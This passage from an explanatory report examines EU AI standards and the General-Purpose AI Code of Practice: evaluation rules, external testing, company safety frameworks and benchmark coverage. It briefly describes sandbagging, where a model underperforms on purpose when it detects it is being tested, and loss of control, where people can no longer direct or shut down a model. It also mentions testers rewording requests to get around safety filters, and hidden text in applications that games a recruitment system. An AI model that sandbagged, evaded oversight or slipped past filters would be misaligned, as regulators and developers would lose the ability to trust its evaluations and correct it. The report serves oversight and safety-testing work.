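| Robustness | How many of 1,000 decisions change when the same application has a different layout | Whether 10 changes are tolerable, or 50 |
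| Cybersecurity | How often hidden text in an application gets an unsuitable person shortlisted | How much effort to expect from a cheat |

EN 18286 would add the names of the people who made the decisions in the last column, the dates they made them, and a procedure for reviewing those decisions when complaints come in. A rival company could instead aim for equal shortlisting rates, set its accuracy limit at 80 per cent, and produce an equally orderly file.

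The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act, so neither file protects its owner from other laws. A rejected applicant could still bring a claim under equality law. Judges may settle some of the questions that the standards leave open, but only after the program has rejected people.

### Management first, tests later

There are good reasons to standardise management before tests. Companies already know how to assign responsibility, keep records and handle complaints, whereas tests for AI go out of date quickly. If JTC 21 had fixed the tests in 2023, when the Commission sent its request, they would have barely covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with less human direction. The EU's 2026 list of technologies for appointing notified bodies still classes agents as "emerging".

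Records are also useful in themselves. If a rejected applicant complains, an authority needs to know which version of the program made the decision, what data the company trained it on, and what earlier tests found. Without a management standard, some companies couldn't provide this information.

Critics object that this approach produces paperwork, because a company can follow every procedure and still run weak tests, and that it leaves moral choices to firms with a commercial interest in the outcome. The recruitment example supports both objections. The draft of EN 18286 describes how to consult the people an AI system affects about their fundamental rights, but only in an "informative" annex, which is guidance and not a requirement.

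The European Commission's own criteria partly support the objection. The Commission says it will judge AI standards by a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company or its competence and resources. The draft of EN 18286 has whole clauses on competence and resources, but these are hard to avoid in a standard for Article 17, which itself places a duty on the company. The later standards are about the systems, so this reason doesn't apply to them. If they require only that a provider choose and justify a measure, they are unlikely to meet the criteria as written.

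More detailed standards would still involve a moral choice. If JTC 21 required recruitment software to have equal miss rates, a private committee would make that choice instead of a private company. Gornet and Maxwell's objection to pass marks also applies, since a permitted gap between groups could become a permitted level of discrimination. It would be more useful to prescribe what the provider must report. A standard could require results on several named measures for every large enough group, with the provider's reasons for preferring one measure. Authorities could then compare products, and a company that had chosen the most flattering measure would also have to report its results on the others. This would not need a pass mark, and the tests in the example are simple enough to standardise now.

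Because the management standard, EN 18286, came first, buyers may also overestimate what following it shows. BSI explained the standard to companies in a webinar in July 2026, before the Commission had cited it. An employer that sees a supplier claim to follow the EU's first AI standard could easily take this as evidence that the software is accurate and fair, which the presumption of conformity doesn't cover.

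### Who sits on the committee

If the standards involve moral choices, it matters who writes them. National standards bodies appoint the experts in JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

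The European Commission replied that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also defended industry's role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes specialised knowledge and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, no company that provides AI systems could take part.

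Outsiders can't check either side's account. The questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list there shows only which national body appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who said what. Even a reliable headcount wouldn't fully show each group's influence. "Independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and an expert whose employer pays for full-time work on standards can draft far more text than a volunteer who attends once a month.

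Groups outside big business have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, the consumer organisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the start. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37m a year, and the trade union confederation €366,000, but this has to cover standards of every kind, not just AI. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

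### Who can read the standards

Standards bodies fund part of their work by selling the standards they write. *Public.Resource.Org* concerned a request to the Commission for copies of several standards. In its March 2024 judgment, the Court of Justice held that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing cited harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law.

The European Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once they are cited. A standard has no legal effect before then, so the Commission argues that the judgment doesn't apply to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. On this reasoning, the public gained a right of access to EN 18286 on 14 October 2026. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, still lists the German edition from €149.80. People have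 a right to request a copy from the Commission, but the standards bodies don't have to put the text online for free.

The price of a standard is trivial for a bank buying credit-scoring software. It matters more to a rejected applicant, a small charity or a student, especially if six or seven standards together cost around €1,000. But the secrecy of the drafts is probably the greater problem. Except during the enquiry period, outsiders can see the text only when it is too late to change it, and a measure of fairness could be chosen before most of the people it affects have heard of the choice.

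The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025 and closed it on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed the content of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later she publicised the request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

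An Ombudsman's suggestions aren't binding, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that make their own rules. But the Commission has some leverage, because it issues the requests for standards, helps pay for the work and decides which standards to cite. Its June 2025 request requires the standards bodies to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. The Commission could ask them to publish those reports, along with the experts' affiliations, while most of the AI standards are still in draft.

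## The EU Code of Practice: what evidence it asks for

The standards for high-risk systems are late, and the Commission has not requested any for general-purpose AI models. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform many different tasks, and the AI Act regulates their providers separately from the companies that build products on them. Providers instead have the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while its Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of the most advanced models. Unlike EN 18286, the Safety and Security chapter calls for detailed evidence about what the model itself can do.

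### What following the Code proves

Article 55 of the Act applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities. Their providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*, second paragraph). The same rule applies to the duties of all providers of general-purpose models (European Commission, *Article 53*). Only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

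Samwald, Bengio and colleagues also warn, in the first objective of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could therefore find that a company had followed the Code but still broken Article 55, without first having to rebut a presumption of compliance.

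Following a code does not give a presumption of conformity, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025) explains. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, wrongly told readers that it does until formal standards exist. The mistake is understandable, because the Commission strongly supports the Code. On 1 August 2025 it issued an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports. It also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods offer. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls the Code the "default" way of demonstrating compliance, which is a fair description in practice.

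Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Act no longer explains what it means for a code to be "approved", although Articles 53 and 55 still use the term. Article 56 used to let the Commission approve a code through a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU. The new text, on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, removes that power and has the Commission assess whether a code covers the legal duties and publish the result. The missing explanation probably makes little difference while the Commission tells companies they can rely on the Code.

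The Code could remain the main compliance route for years. The European Parliament's research service noted in October 2026 that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, 41 months passed between the first request and the first citation of a standard. At that pace, a request made in January 2027 would lead to a cited standard in mid-2030. Under recital 117 of the Act, the AI Office would also have to judge the standard suitable.

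### Who the chairs wrote it for

The Commission appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. They spent nine months drafting the text and revising it after comments from providers, civil society and other experts. Companies had already made voluntary safety commitments. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from leading companies' public documents that are relevant to each safety measure in the third draft.

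In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the safety duties. But the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass this threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or find a better one. Otherwise, evidence requirements designed for a few very rich companies would apply to many others.

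The Act's *Article 56* mentions key performance indicators, which measure whether participants are achieving a code's aims, but the chairs dropped them in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A likely reason is that the final chapter calls for methods that improve over time, and fixed indicators would have tied companies to the methods of early 2025. Companies could also have met some indicators, such as a target number of tests, with weak tests. Without indicators, however, it is harder to compare companies' evidence.

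### One model, from training to release

The company and test results in this example are invented, but the steps and deadlines come from the chapter. The company has signed the Code and is training its most capable model so far.

| When | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| During training and afterwards | Run lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen |
| No later than 4 weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and 2 weeks before release | Give final internal approval to its Safety and Security Framework |
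| Within 5 business days of that approval | Give the AI Office the full Framework |
| Before release | Complete a full assessment of the risks |
| By release | Give the AI Office the Model Report |
| Every 6 months after release, with some exceptions | Update the Model Report, if this is still one of its most capable models |
| Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the Framework | Assess whether the Framework is adequate and whether staff follow it |

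The Framework describes how the company will assess and limit systemic risk. It sets out the trigger points, the levels of risk the company will accept, the safeguards needed at each level, and who is responsible. It must also include an estimate, with reasons, of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has already reached.

Every signatory must then examine four specified risks:

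- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it easier to carry out an attack or cause an accident, or makes the harm worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example on power or water supplies.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

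The company must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one of its cyber scenarios, a small criminal group with modest skills uses the model to break into a water company's control system.

During training, the company runs an automated test each time the amount of computing used doubles. The test has 100 practice break-ins, and the model gets one attempt at each. These lighter tests don't have to meet the chapter's full standards of rigour, but a worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment. In the last test before the full assessment, the model succeeds at 20 of the 100 break-ins.

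### The full evaluations

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets quality standards for the evaluations that count towards release. The results must be accurate in the test setting, indicate well how the model would behave outside it, and be reproducible. The company could support the accuracy of its results by using a large enough sample and keeping the test questions out of the training data. To support their relevance outside the test, it could describe how the practice network differs from a real water company's.

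The company must also make a serious effort to bring out everything the model can do, which the chapter calls elicitation. This includes giving the model tools and more computing time, and training it further for the test. The effort must at least match what the criminals in the scenario could manage. It must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse because it detects that it is being tested.

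Elicitation can change the result enormously. Criminals don't have to stop after one attempt, so the company now allows ten. If the model had a 20 per cent chance on every task, and the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once on

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent of them.

If instead the model always succeeded at the same 20 tasks and never at the other 80, ten attempts at each task would still give 20 per cent. The single-attempt result fits either case, so the company has to run the longer test, in which the model succeeds at 46 tasks.

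The company must then test its safeguards adversarially too. If it relies on a filter that blocks requests for help with an attack, its testers try to get around the filter by rewording the request or retraining the model. The more the decision to release the model depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company has to test that safeguard.

Appendix 3 also covers the people who run the tests. A team needs technical skill and knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a PhD or three years' relevant work. It should have adequate computing power, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. A hurried team with limited access can easily miss a harm and report that the model is harmless.

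Outside evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access, information and time. They can't depend on the company financially or be under its control when they reach conclusions. The company can do without them in two cases: if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if the company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable because qualified evaluators for some risks may be scarce, but a company might also fail to find any because it offers unattractive terms.

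After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the model unless the model counts as "similarly safe". The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These requirements are unusually open compared with those for aircraft software.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

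The chapter sets no pass marks for these tests. For each of the four specified risks, the company defines measurable tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that stop working.

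Suppose the company decided in advance that a model reaches the next cyber tier, and needs stronger safeguards, if it succeeds at half the practice break-ins. With 46 successes out of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 56 per cent, so the company can't tell whether the model's true success rate is above or below the threshold. With a proper margin, it would treat the tier as reached. It could also run 1,000 tasks, and if the model again succeeded at 46 per cent, the interval would narrow to about 43 to 49 per cent. Even then, somebody might build a tool after release that raises the model's success rate above 50 per cent.

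A competitor could set the line at 70 per cent, or use easier tasks, as long as it could justify the choice. The recruitment company has much the same freedom under the high-risk rules, but under the Code the AI Office receives the reasoning without having to ask for it.

### The Model Report

In the Model Report, the company has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. This makes the report very similar to an assurance case, although the chapter doesn't prescribe a structure for the argument. For example, the company might write that the cyber risk remains acceptable as long as no outside tool raises the model's success rate above 50 per cent.

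The supporting evidence includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and explains how the company ran and scored each test and brought out the model's capabilities. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random samples are a sensible check because the company can't choose samples that make the model look safest. The report also covers any available reports from outside evaluators and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

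The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. A company acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. In aviation and medical devices, by contrast, an authority or notified body usually reviews the evidence before release.

The public sees less of this evidence, because the company has to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Report only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove commercially sensitive details.

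### Clauses meant to keep methods current

The strongest protection against testing practices becoming fixed is the duty to use methods that are at least "state of the art". The chapter defines best practice as the methods providers accept as best at a given time, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. A company therefore can't defend a weak test on the grounds that all its competitors use it. It may use a less advanced method only if that method conclusively rules out the risk.

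The duty continues after release. The company must update its Model Report if evaluation methods improve enough to undermine its reasons for going ahead, even if the model hasn't changed. For example, if researchers published a technique in September that let the same model succeed at 70 of the 100 break-ins, the company would have to reopen the decision it made in June.

How well this works depends on who decides what the state of the art is. Medical device makers moved to the newer risk management standard before the Commission cited it because their assessors insisted. General-purpose models have no notified bodies to assess them, so the AI Office will have to insist on newer methods itself. The chairs wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff and recommended a separate team to follow developments at the frontier, because they said nobody was assigned to do so. The Act makes the task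 harder because Article 55 calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". New methods are rarely standardised, and by the time one is, researchers may have a better one.

Under recital (f) of the chapter, a company that can demonstrate equal or better safety by other, more efficient means should have its method recognised as an advance in the state of the art and considered for wider use. This is more open to alternatives than the FAA's approach, under which an approved alternative remains one company's private arrangement. But a recital explains a text's aims and is not a commitment, and the chapter doesn't set out how to propose an alternative or how soon the AI Office should answer. Equal safety would also be hard to demonstrate when the harm is a rare catastrophe, so in practice a company may have to run the old and new methods side by side.

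The Code's provision on records requires a company to be able to justify its choice of method, whether it relies on best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

In the yearly Framework assessment, the company must consider whether its own procedures suit its current models and those it expects to develop or sell over the next 12 months, and whether its staff have followed them. Because the company does this assessment itself, it is likely to catch procedures that have become outdated but less likely to catch ones that were too weak from the start.

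None of this updates the Code, and the chapter has no timetable for revision. The chairs asked the Commission to publish an updating mechanism alongside the Code, with regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in very rare cases. Between updates, they wanted the AI Office to keep giving guidance on compliance as the technology changes. The Commission had not published a revised Code by September 2026, when its website still offered the July 2025 text. On the chairs' suggested schedule, the first review would be due in July 2027. Revision is also less urgent for evaluations than it would be if the Code listed fixed tests, because the Code requires evaluations to be state of the art.

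### What could fix practice all the same

The comparison with "similarly safe" models is the part most likely to preserve old evidence. A company picks a safe reference model, usually one of its own, because it needs full information about it. A new model qualifies as similarly safe for a particular risk if it meets these conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
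- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- There are no known differences between the models, or other reasons, to expect a material increase in risk.

The company then does not need outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly reports.

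This saves effort where little has changed, such as for a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model. But it resembles the FDA's 510(k) comparisons and has some of the same weaknesses. A model that was already on the market before the Code's publication can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it by the Code's methods, much as the earliest 510(k) predicates qualified because they were already being sold. The company must have no reasonable grounds to think the old model's risks are unacceptable, but it may meet this condition only because it never tested the model well.

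Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose a company releases a new version every three months, compares each with the one before, and treats a rise of one percentage point on a benchmark as minor. After two years the model could score eight points higher, even though no single comparison showed a notable change. The chapter doesn't expressly require a comparison with the first model in the series. The AI Office could object that the total increase was material, and the chapter's instruction to interpret every measure in light of its purpose would support that objection. Requiring a new full evaluation after a certain number of releases would be simpler.

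The Code has one safeguard against relying on a discredited reference model. If a model loses its reference status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The chapter's lists of methods could have a similar but weaker effect. Its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a harmful task with and without the model's help. The list is broad and companies can choose other methods, but a cautious compliance team may treat it as complete. The team may also treat 20 business days as the standard time for evaluation, though the chapter gives that figure only as an example. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide. If companies everywhere use the same minimum,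 it can easily become all that most of them do.

The rules on security are stricter. Appendix 4 lists specific protections, such as multi-factor authentication and encryption with at least 256-bit security. A company that departs from the listed measures must achieve the same objective by other means and justify this in its Model Report. This requirement is much closer to the equivalence test in aviation. The approach seems less risky for security than it would be for evaluations, because engineers have used most of the listed protections for years and know what they are for.

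### The report on Commitment 8

Official explanations can also turn a flexible text into a fixed one. Commitment 8 concerns who in a company is responsible for systemic risk, whether they have enough resources, and whether the company has a healthy attitude to risk. Its first measure already contains an accepted route of its own. The measure counts as fulfilled if, as appropriate for the risks, a company makes four arrangements:

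| Responsibility | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing risk management | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risks | Executives who run activities such as research or product development |
| Supporting and monitoring this work | An executive without those duties, such as a chief risk officer |
| Checking that the system works | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

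This is a presumption that the company has followed one measure of the Code, not that it has obeyed the Act.

On 28 October 2026 the EU's Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. It analyses the legal meaning of the commitment's three measures, compares them with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and recommends what companies should do first. It also includes a detailed checklist for the measure on responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification.

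Companies have good reason to follow the checklist closely. The chapter requires companies to interpret it in accordance with any AI Office guidance, and although it is unclear whether this report counts as such guidance, few compliance teams would risk ignoring it. Close adherence may well produce good results for this subject, because ideas about who should supervise whom change slowly, and a checklist can catch mistakes such as putting the head of product in charge of checking the product's risks. A similar checklist for cyber evaluations would be riskier, because a list of suitable tasks could be out of date within months. If the Commission publishes more reports of this kind, it would do better to explain the purpose of each evaluation than to list acceptable tests.

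The signatories could also settle on common evaluation methods. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently, and the chapter encourages them to share methods. Sharing should make good tests cheaper and results easier to compare. But because so few companies are involved, a method they all find convenient could become hard to replace.

### Who signed and who refused

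The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the smaller signatories don't provide models with systemic risk, so in practice they don't have to follow the safety chapter. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has published an account of how its safety work fits the Code.

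Meta refused to sign the Code. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. His objection about scope has some merit where the chapter is much more specific than the law, as with the 30-day limit on delaying outside evaluators' findings. But refusing leaves Meta with more legal uncertainty than signing would, because it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The AI Office will probably compare those methods with the Code, since it has no other text as detailed.

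xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright rules an overreach. The Commission accepted the partial signature, and xAI must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Its choice suggests that, for at least one company critical of the Code, the safety evidence was not the main obstacle.

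Civil society groups took part in the drafting, and some welcomed the result. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and campaign groups, contributed to the text and supports it as a source of clear guidance (*Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*). The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

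## What frontier developers have produced under the Code

Companies send their Model Reports to the AI Office, so outsiders have to judge the Code's effect from what the companies choose to publish. These published documents have changed since July 2025, but most of the changes are hard to attribute to the Code, partly because its safety chapter largely codified what leading companies already did.

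### What companies already did

At a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, many leading developers promised to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in March 2025. The shared elements include testing models during training as well as before and after release, arranging internal and external oversight, and updating the framework over time. All of these later appeared in the Code.

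Stelling and colleagues found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures in the Code's third draft. This is good evidence that the Code covered subjects companies had already written about. But they warned readers not to treat it as a finding of compliance, since a passage can be relevant to a measure and still commit the company to much less than the measure requires.

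*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on 65 criteria each, five months after the Code appeared. All twelve scored well below half marks, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have reached only about half. The criteria are stricter than the Code in places, so a low score isn't a breach. But the scores suggest that requiring only the industry's best practice would have left a lot of room for improvement, which favours the Code's more demanding "state of the art" standard.

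### Five frameworks from 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code's measures with five developers' frameworks. The institute made the same comparison for safeguards in *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) and for decisions and responsibilities in *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The table uses the versions of the frameworks that the institute compared.

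| Developer and date of framework | Timing | Safety chapter | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | 12 weeks before the Code | Signed | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic, 14 May 2025 | 8 weeks before | Signed | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; AI that does AI research |
| Meta, 14 July 2025 | 4 days after | Refused | Cyber, chemical and biological |
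| xAI, 20 August 2025 | 6 weeks after | Signed | Malicious use, loss of control |
| Google DeepMind, 22 September 2025 | 11 weeks after | Signed | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment |

Meta refused to sign the Code but published a new version four days after the Code came out, so a revision in the summer of 2025 is not by itself evidence of the Code's influence.

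Harmful manipulation is a better test of whether the Code had an effect, because it is one of the four risks that every signatory must examine and companies had paid it less attention than weapons or hacking. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, which is consistent with the Code having an effect, although Google may have had other reasons.

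Companies also use different kinds of acceptance criteria. METR found in March that xAI relied on quantitative benchmarks much more than most other developers did. xAI's August framework allows deployment only if the model is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Outsiders can at least check and criticise this number. Most of the other companies describe their thresholds in words, such as giving significant help to a novice who wants to build a weapon, and then have to decide whether their test results show that a model has reached them.

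Anthropic has also changed the form of its evidence by separating its legal and voluntary documents. It now has a compliance framework for California's law and other regulatory requirements, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and reflects, in Anthropic's words, "what we believe best practices should be". The separation could help methods improve, because a company can experiment in a voluntary policy without creating new legal duties. But it also gives the company a reason to put its most demanding promises where no regulator will enforce them.

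### Why the cause is uncertain

California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026, after the Code's duties began but before their enforcement did. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic released its compliance plan in December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) lists cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control among the risks the plan covers. The Code requires signatories to examine all of these risks. If a company started reporting on loss of control in early 2026, the reason could be the California law, the Code, both, or the models' growing abilities.

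The Code's effect is easier to see in evidence that only the Code requires, such as assessments of harmful manipulation, than in a comparison of signatories with Meta, which didn't sign the Code but is also subject to California's law. This evidence would still show only part of the effect, because the Code may also have led companies to do more thorough work on risks that both the Code and California's law cover.

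Much of the evidence specific to the Code is in the Model Reports. Many companies publish a system card with a new model, where outsiders can read that the company tried hard to bring out the model's abilities. But outsiders generally can't see the random samples of the model's answers that the AI Office receives, or the full reasoning behind the decision to release the model. A company could therefore have improved its private evidence a great deal without changing its system cards much, or published longer system cards without testing any better.

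### METR's template

A company writing its first framework can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for an imaginary developer. METR last updated it on 13 August 2025, five weeks after the Code appeared. An earlier version followed the Code's third draft. METR put the text in the public domain and offers it as a Word file, with sample wording in some sections and placeholders in others.

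The sample risk tiers are much more specific than the Code:

- **Cyber offence:** the model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours, at no more than the cost of hiring one.
- **Chemical and biological weapons:** the model gives non-experts enough help to make an attack that kills more than 100 people significantly more likely to succeed.
- **AI research:** the model can complete, half the time, machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work.

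METR left a placeholder for harmful manipulation. It also warned that the Code doesn't prescribe any of these tiers and that their safeguards might not be sufficient.

The template partly reuses companies' own practice. METR drew on its comparison of existing policies, and the template treats a model as having reached the weapons tier if it does about as well on biological tests as three models whose developers had already taken extra precautions. This gives a newcomer a serious framework for little work. But a figure that METR offered as an example could become the usual one, much as an 80 per cent goal spread among makers of triage software without a published reason. The Code provides some protection against this, because the company has to write a harder tier once a model can do eight-hour tasks. It is unclear how many companies have used the template, since anyone can copy public-domain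 text without acknowledging it.

### What public benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and companies have long used benchmarks to show how good their models are. Benchmarks would be an easy source of evidence for the Code if they measured the right things. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies that the Code tells companies to consider. They checked the model's output against 597 questions that human experts had labelled.

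On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance, and about 7 per cent concerned everything else. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because about 59 per cent of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on 57 subjects, and another 30 per cent came from a test of social bias. Neither was designed to test whether a model can escape its developer's control. The researchers left out coding tests, and their sample didn't include the biological tests from SecureBio that OpenAI and Anthropic both used. The study is therefore good evidence that companies can't satisfy the Code with popular benchmarks alone, but weak evidence about the specialised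 tests they run for dangerous abilities. It matters most for the Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models, which relies on lightweight benchmarks. If a company chose benchmarks like these six, a new model could look no riskier than the old one because the benchmarks didn't measure the risk.

Specialised safety benchmarks vary in quality by subject. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes cybersecurity tests as quite mature and tests for harmful manipulation as at an early stage. Language models wrote the questions for many of the benchmarks, which can make the results unreliable. Vanschoren also considers human red-teaming indispensable, because a fixed test may miss harms that its designers didn't foresee.

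### A public index of systemic risk

In September 2026, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues tried to build public evidence on the Code's four specified risks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, they tested 18 models using 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. Because models may have seen the original questions in training, the researchers scored only altered versions. They changed each request in four ways, such as its wording or tone, and then placed it in a simulated job with documents, earlier conversation and pressure to finish a task.

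The table gives the scores out of 100 for six of the nine developers, with higher scores meaning safer responses.

| Developer | Safety chapter | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 85.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 | 73.5 |
| OpenAI | Signed | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 67.5 |
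| xAI | Signed | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 |
| Google | Signed | 60.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 37.4 | 50.9 |
| Meta | Refused | 37.5 | 34.3 | 32.5 | 31.3 | 33.9 |
| Mistral | Signed | 9.4 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 26.7 | 17.9 |

Mistral signed the Code but scored lowest, below Meta, which did not sign, so a signature is a poor guide to how a company's models behave. The scores don't measure how well a company assesses its risks. Emmerson and colleagues contrast their index with the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, which rates companies' safety practices and governance. A company could do well on one index and badly on the other.

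Users of the dashboard can choose between an average score and a worst-case score, which counts only the model's poorest response to each item. Under the worst-case rule, the 18 models' scores fall by 14 to 37 points. A fall of this size need not mean that the model has a hidden weakness. Suppose a model responds safely 90 per cent of the time to every version of every item, purely at random. Its average score is 90, but the chance that all five responses to an item are safe is

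0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent,

so its worst-case score is 59, a fall of 31 points. The worst case is still worth knowing, because an attacker can try five versions of a request and use whichever one works. But it gives a harsher result the more versions the testers try, so two worst-case scores are comparable only if the testers made the same number of attempts.

The altered versions also introduce some error. A person compared a sample of them with the originals and found that 17 per cent no longer tested the same harm. The problem was worst for harmful manipulation.

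The dashboard also lets users count a model's general ability against it. With s as the safety score, c as a measure of capability and w as the weight the user chooses, the result is

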